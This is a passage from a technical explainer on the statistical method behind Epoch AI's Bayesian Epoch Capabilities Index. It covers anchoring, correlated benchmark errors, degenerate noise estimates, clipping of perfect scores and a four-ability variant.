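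Epoch AI includes an AI system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. It then uses all of that system's scores, including those near 0% or 100%. It publishes the average of the system's posterior distribution, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The conversion to ECI points fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their scores therefore have no uncertainty by definition, and every other system's interval is for its position relative to these two. If the estimated distance between the two anchors were 5% too small, a system whose true score is 174 would get about 176.

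Errors in the anchors move all the leading systems in the same direction, so checking whether their intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. The Bayesian version can instead use the share of posterior draws in which one system is ahead of another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

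These probabilities are based on the assumption that errors are independent between benchmarks. Suppose each system had five software scores and five mathematics scores, all equally informative, and the errors correlated 0.3 within each group. The standard error would then be about 1.5 times the one calculated under independence, and a reported probability of 99% should be about 94%. Even a correct 99% would apply only to the general scale, and Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on software engineering.

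The change of method had little effect on the scores themselves. According to Bogaart and colleagues, scores for systems stronger than GPT-4 changed by about 1 point on average. Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 by early November. New benchmark results may explain part of that rise, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data.

### Capabilities as separate unknowns

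Like the triad formula, the ECI assumes one capability and independent errors. It relates capability to score with a curve instead of a straight line, so it can use scores near the floor or ceiling. It also treats each system's capability as a separate unknown with a flat prior, rather than as a draw from a population with some mean and variance.

This suits a collection of AI systems that isn't a random sample. It also means the index doesn't shrink a system's estimate towards the collection's average, so the estimates are more like Bartlett scores than regression scores.

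But Anderson and Rubin showed that if capabilities are treated as separate unknowns and each benchmark has its own noise level, the likelihood (the probability density the statistical model gives to the observed scores) has no maximum. In the linear model, an analyst can choose each system's capability to predict its score on benchmark A exactly, which makes every residual on A zero. With 30 systems, each halving of A's noise standard deviation then multiplies the likelihood by 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the likelihood grows without limit as the noise approaches zero.

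Ordinary factor analysis avoids this because it treats capabilities as draws from a distribution. If A were a perfect measure of capability, the correlation between B and C would have to be 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.45. The actual correlation is 0.56, which is evidence against A being perfect. When each capability is a separate unknown, the likelihood doesn't penalize this mismatch enough to offset the gain from shrinking A's noise.

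The next table shows the problem in the running example, using the true correlations to remove sampling error. The analyst first estimates capability as the plain sum of the three standardised scores and calculates each benchmark's error variance from its residuals. The analyst then gives the less noisy benchmarks more weight, as in the best weighted score, and repeats the process.

| Round | Error variance of A | Error variance of B | Error variance of C |
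|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| True value | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Benchmark A starts with the smallest residuals, so it gets more weight. The capability estimates then follow A more closely, which makes its residuals smaller still. By the sixth round, the estimated capability is almost identical to the score on A. Each step seems reasonable, and every round increases the likelihood.

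The 2025 version of the ECI avoided this problem because it used one noise level for all benchmarks, so fitting a single benchmark perfectly would not make that level zero. An analyst who tried to improve the 2025 version by repeatedly reweighting benchmarks according to their residuals would lose this protection.

### What keeps the noise above zero?

The priors alone do not fully solve the problem. With three benchmarks, 30 systems, and the typical noise and its spread set to their central values, the single most probable combination of capabilities and noise levels could still give one benchmark a noise of less than 0.01 percentage points. The prior makes such a value extremely improbable, but fitting that benchmark's 30 scores almost perfectly can outweigh it.

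Epoch AI's more important protection is that it averages over all plausible capabilities instead of choosing the best-fitting ones. When the noise on A halves, the range of capabilities that fit each system's score on A also halves. With 30 systems, the peak likelihood becomes 2³⁰ times as high, but the region around the peak shrinks by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so the averaged likelihood levels off as the noise approaches zero.

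The averaged likelihood levels off at extremely small noise levels but need not fall, so the data alone may not rule them out. The log-normal prior does, because at its central values the probability of a noise level below 1 percentage point is about two in a million. Averaging and the prior together should therefore keep the noise estimates from collapsing toward zero, but they do not guarantee accurate estimates for benchmarks with few scores, where the result still depends heavily on the prior.

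Measurements of chance error could provide a firmer lower limit on each benchmark's noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses millions of answers to individual questions to measure randomness in the answers ("prediction noise") separately from chance error due to the choice of questions ("data noise"). The variances of these two sources add up to the total variance from chance.

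Suppose a 200-question benchmark has equal numbers of easy questions, which a system answers correctly 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it answers correctly 50% of the time. Its expected score is 70%. Prediction noise contributes 8.5 squared percentage points to the variance and data noise 2.0. The total is 10.5, the same as the variance calculated in the first section from the number of questions.

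Wang found that each benchmark has a characteristic total noise that is highly predictable across pairs of AI systems. This supports using one chance-error parameter per benchmark. It also suggests a better prior for the ECI, one that could keep σ_b above the measured chance error. For 200 independent questions and one run per system, that minimum would be 3.5 percentage points. The remaining noise would estimate how much the benchmark depends on specific skills.

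Epoch AI uses a system's best score on each benchmark, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which complicates the comparison. If scores from some of a system's reasoning settings differ only by chance, taking the best one has the same effect as a developer publishing the best of several variants, and the index would underestimate the part of the noise due to chance. The noise estimate also cannot isolate differences between testers, because the statistical model has one noise level per benchmark, whoever ran the test.

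### Perfect scores

The Beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces 0% with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9% before fitting the index, a step known as clipping. Tim H (2026) criticises the new version for its sensitivity to clipping in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model whose capability is 23 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 99%. An expected score of 99.9% requires 35 points, and 99.99% requires 46. The choice of 99.9%, which no data determine, therefore affects how much capability a perfect score appears to show.

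Suppose an AI system scores 50% on a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 160, and 100% on an easy one with a difficulty of 145. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 and noise of 10 percentage points. The hard benchmark alone would put the system's capability at 160. If the slopes, difficulties and noise levels stay fixed, adding the perfect score gives these estimates.

| Value used for 100% | Most likely capability |
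|---|---|
| 99% | 160.7 |
| 99.9% | 161.8 |
| 99.99% | 162.7 |

The limit matters less for a system with many mid-range scores, and every system in the ECI has at least four. But a one-point change would be enough to alter a close ranking. In the full index, the limit can also affect the estimated slopes, difficulties and noise levels, which in turn affect systems with no perfect scores. Clipping had little effect in the 2025 version, because replacing 100% with 99.9% changes a residual by only 0.1 points.

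Using the same limit for every benchmark also ignores the number of questions. A system with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get a perfect score on 30 questions about 4% of the time, so that score is weak evidence that the true rate is 99.9%. A perfect score on 1,000 questions would be much stronger evidence, but the index records both scores as 99.9%.

A better method would model the number of correct answers directly, with an extra term for skills specific to the benchmark. A perfect score would then be an ordinary result, and its weight would depend on the number of questions. Epoch AI would need to know how many questions each benchmark has, and the method would not suit benchmarks that award partial credit.

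### Four abilities instead of one

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to measure abilities that a single-capability index treats as noise. Its model gives each AI system four abilities, and each benchmark a loading on each ability, a difficulty and a noise level. It also fixes in advance the score expected from random guessing.

The analysis includes groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. Only about 6% of the possible scores are available. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the analysis has to estimate four abilities.

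The scores alone were not enough to settle on one solution. Repeated runs of the fitting process arrived at two different sets of abilities, so the Policy Lab added two assumptions about the order of test-takers:

- A domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The data cannot overrule this.
- Each new AI system in a product line is probably better than the one before, by an amount that grows with the time between releases. The data can overrule this.

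The runs still disagreed about the abilities when the only assumption was the ordering of humans. Adding the second assumption made them agree on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Using three abilities with the same two assumptions again produced two competing solutions.

Even in the final version, four of the ten runs reached a second solution. It used the same four abilities and fitted the scores equally well, but it placed the groups of people and 18 older or small AI systems differently. The leading AI systems hardly moved, but their position relative to people changed. They had probably passed the average human on abstract puzzles in the other six runs, but not in these four. Where a run ends can depend on where it starts, so the six-to-four split does not mean that the majority solution has a 60%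 probability.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. The ECI might not gain as much from more abilities, because this comparison included people. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern, and a single scale cannot represent both patterns.

The observed scores also fell near the middle of their predicted ranges too often. The Policy Lab concludes that the ranges are wider than the data require, the opposite of a collapse towards zero noise. But if the check used the same scores as the fit, some of this crowding is expected, because fitting moves each prediction towards the score it is compared with. With about six scores for four abilities, this effect could be strong. Repeating the check on scores left out of the fit would show whether the noise levels are too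 high.
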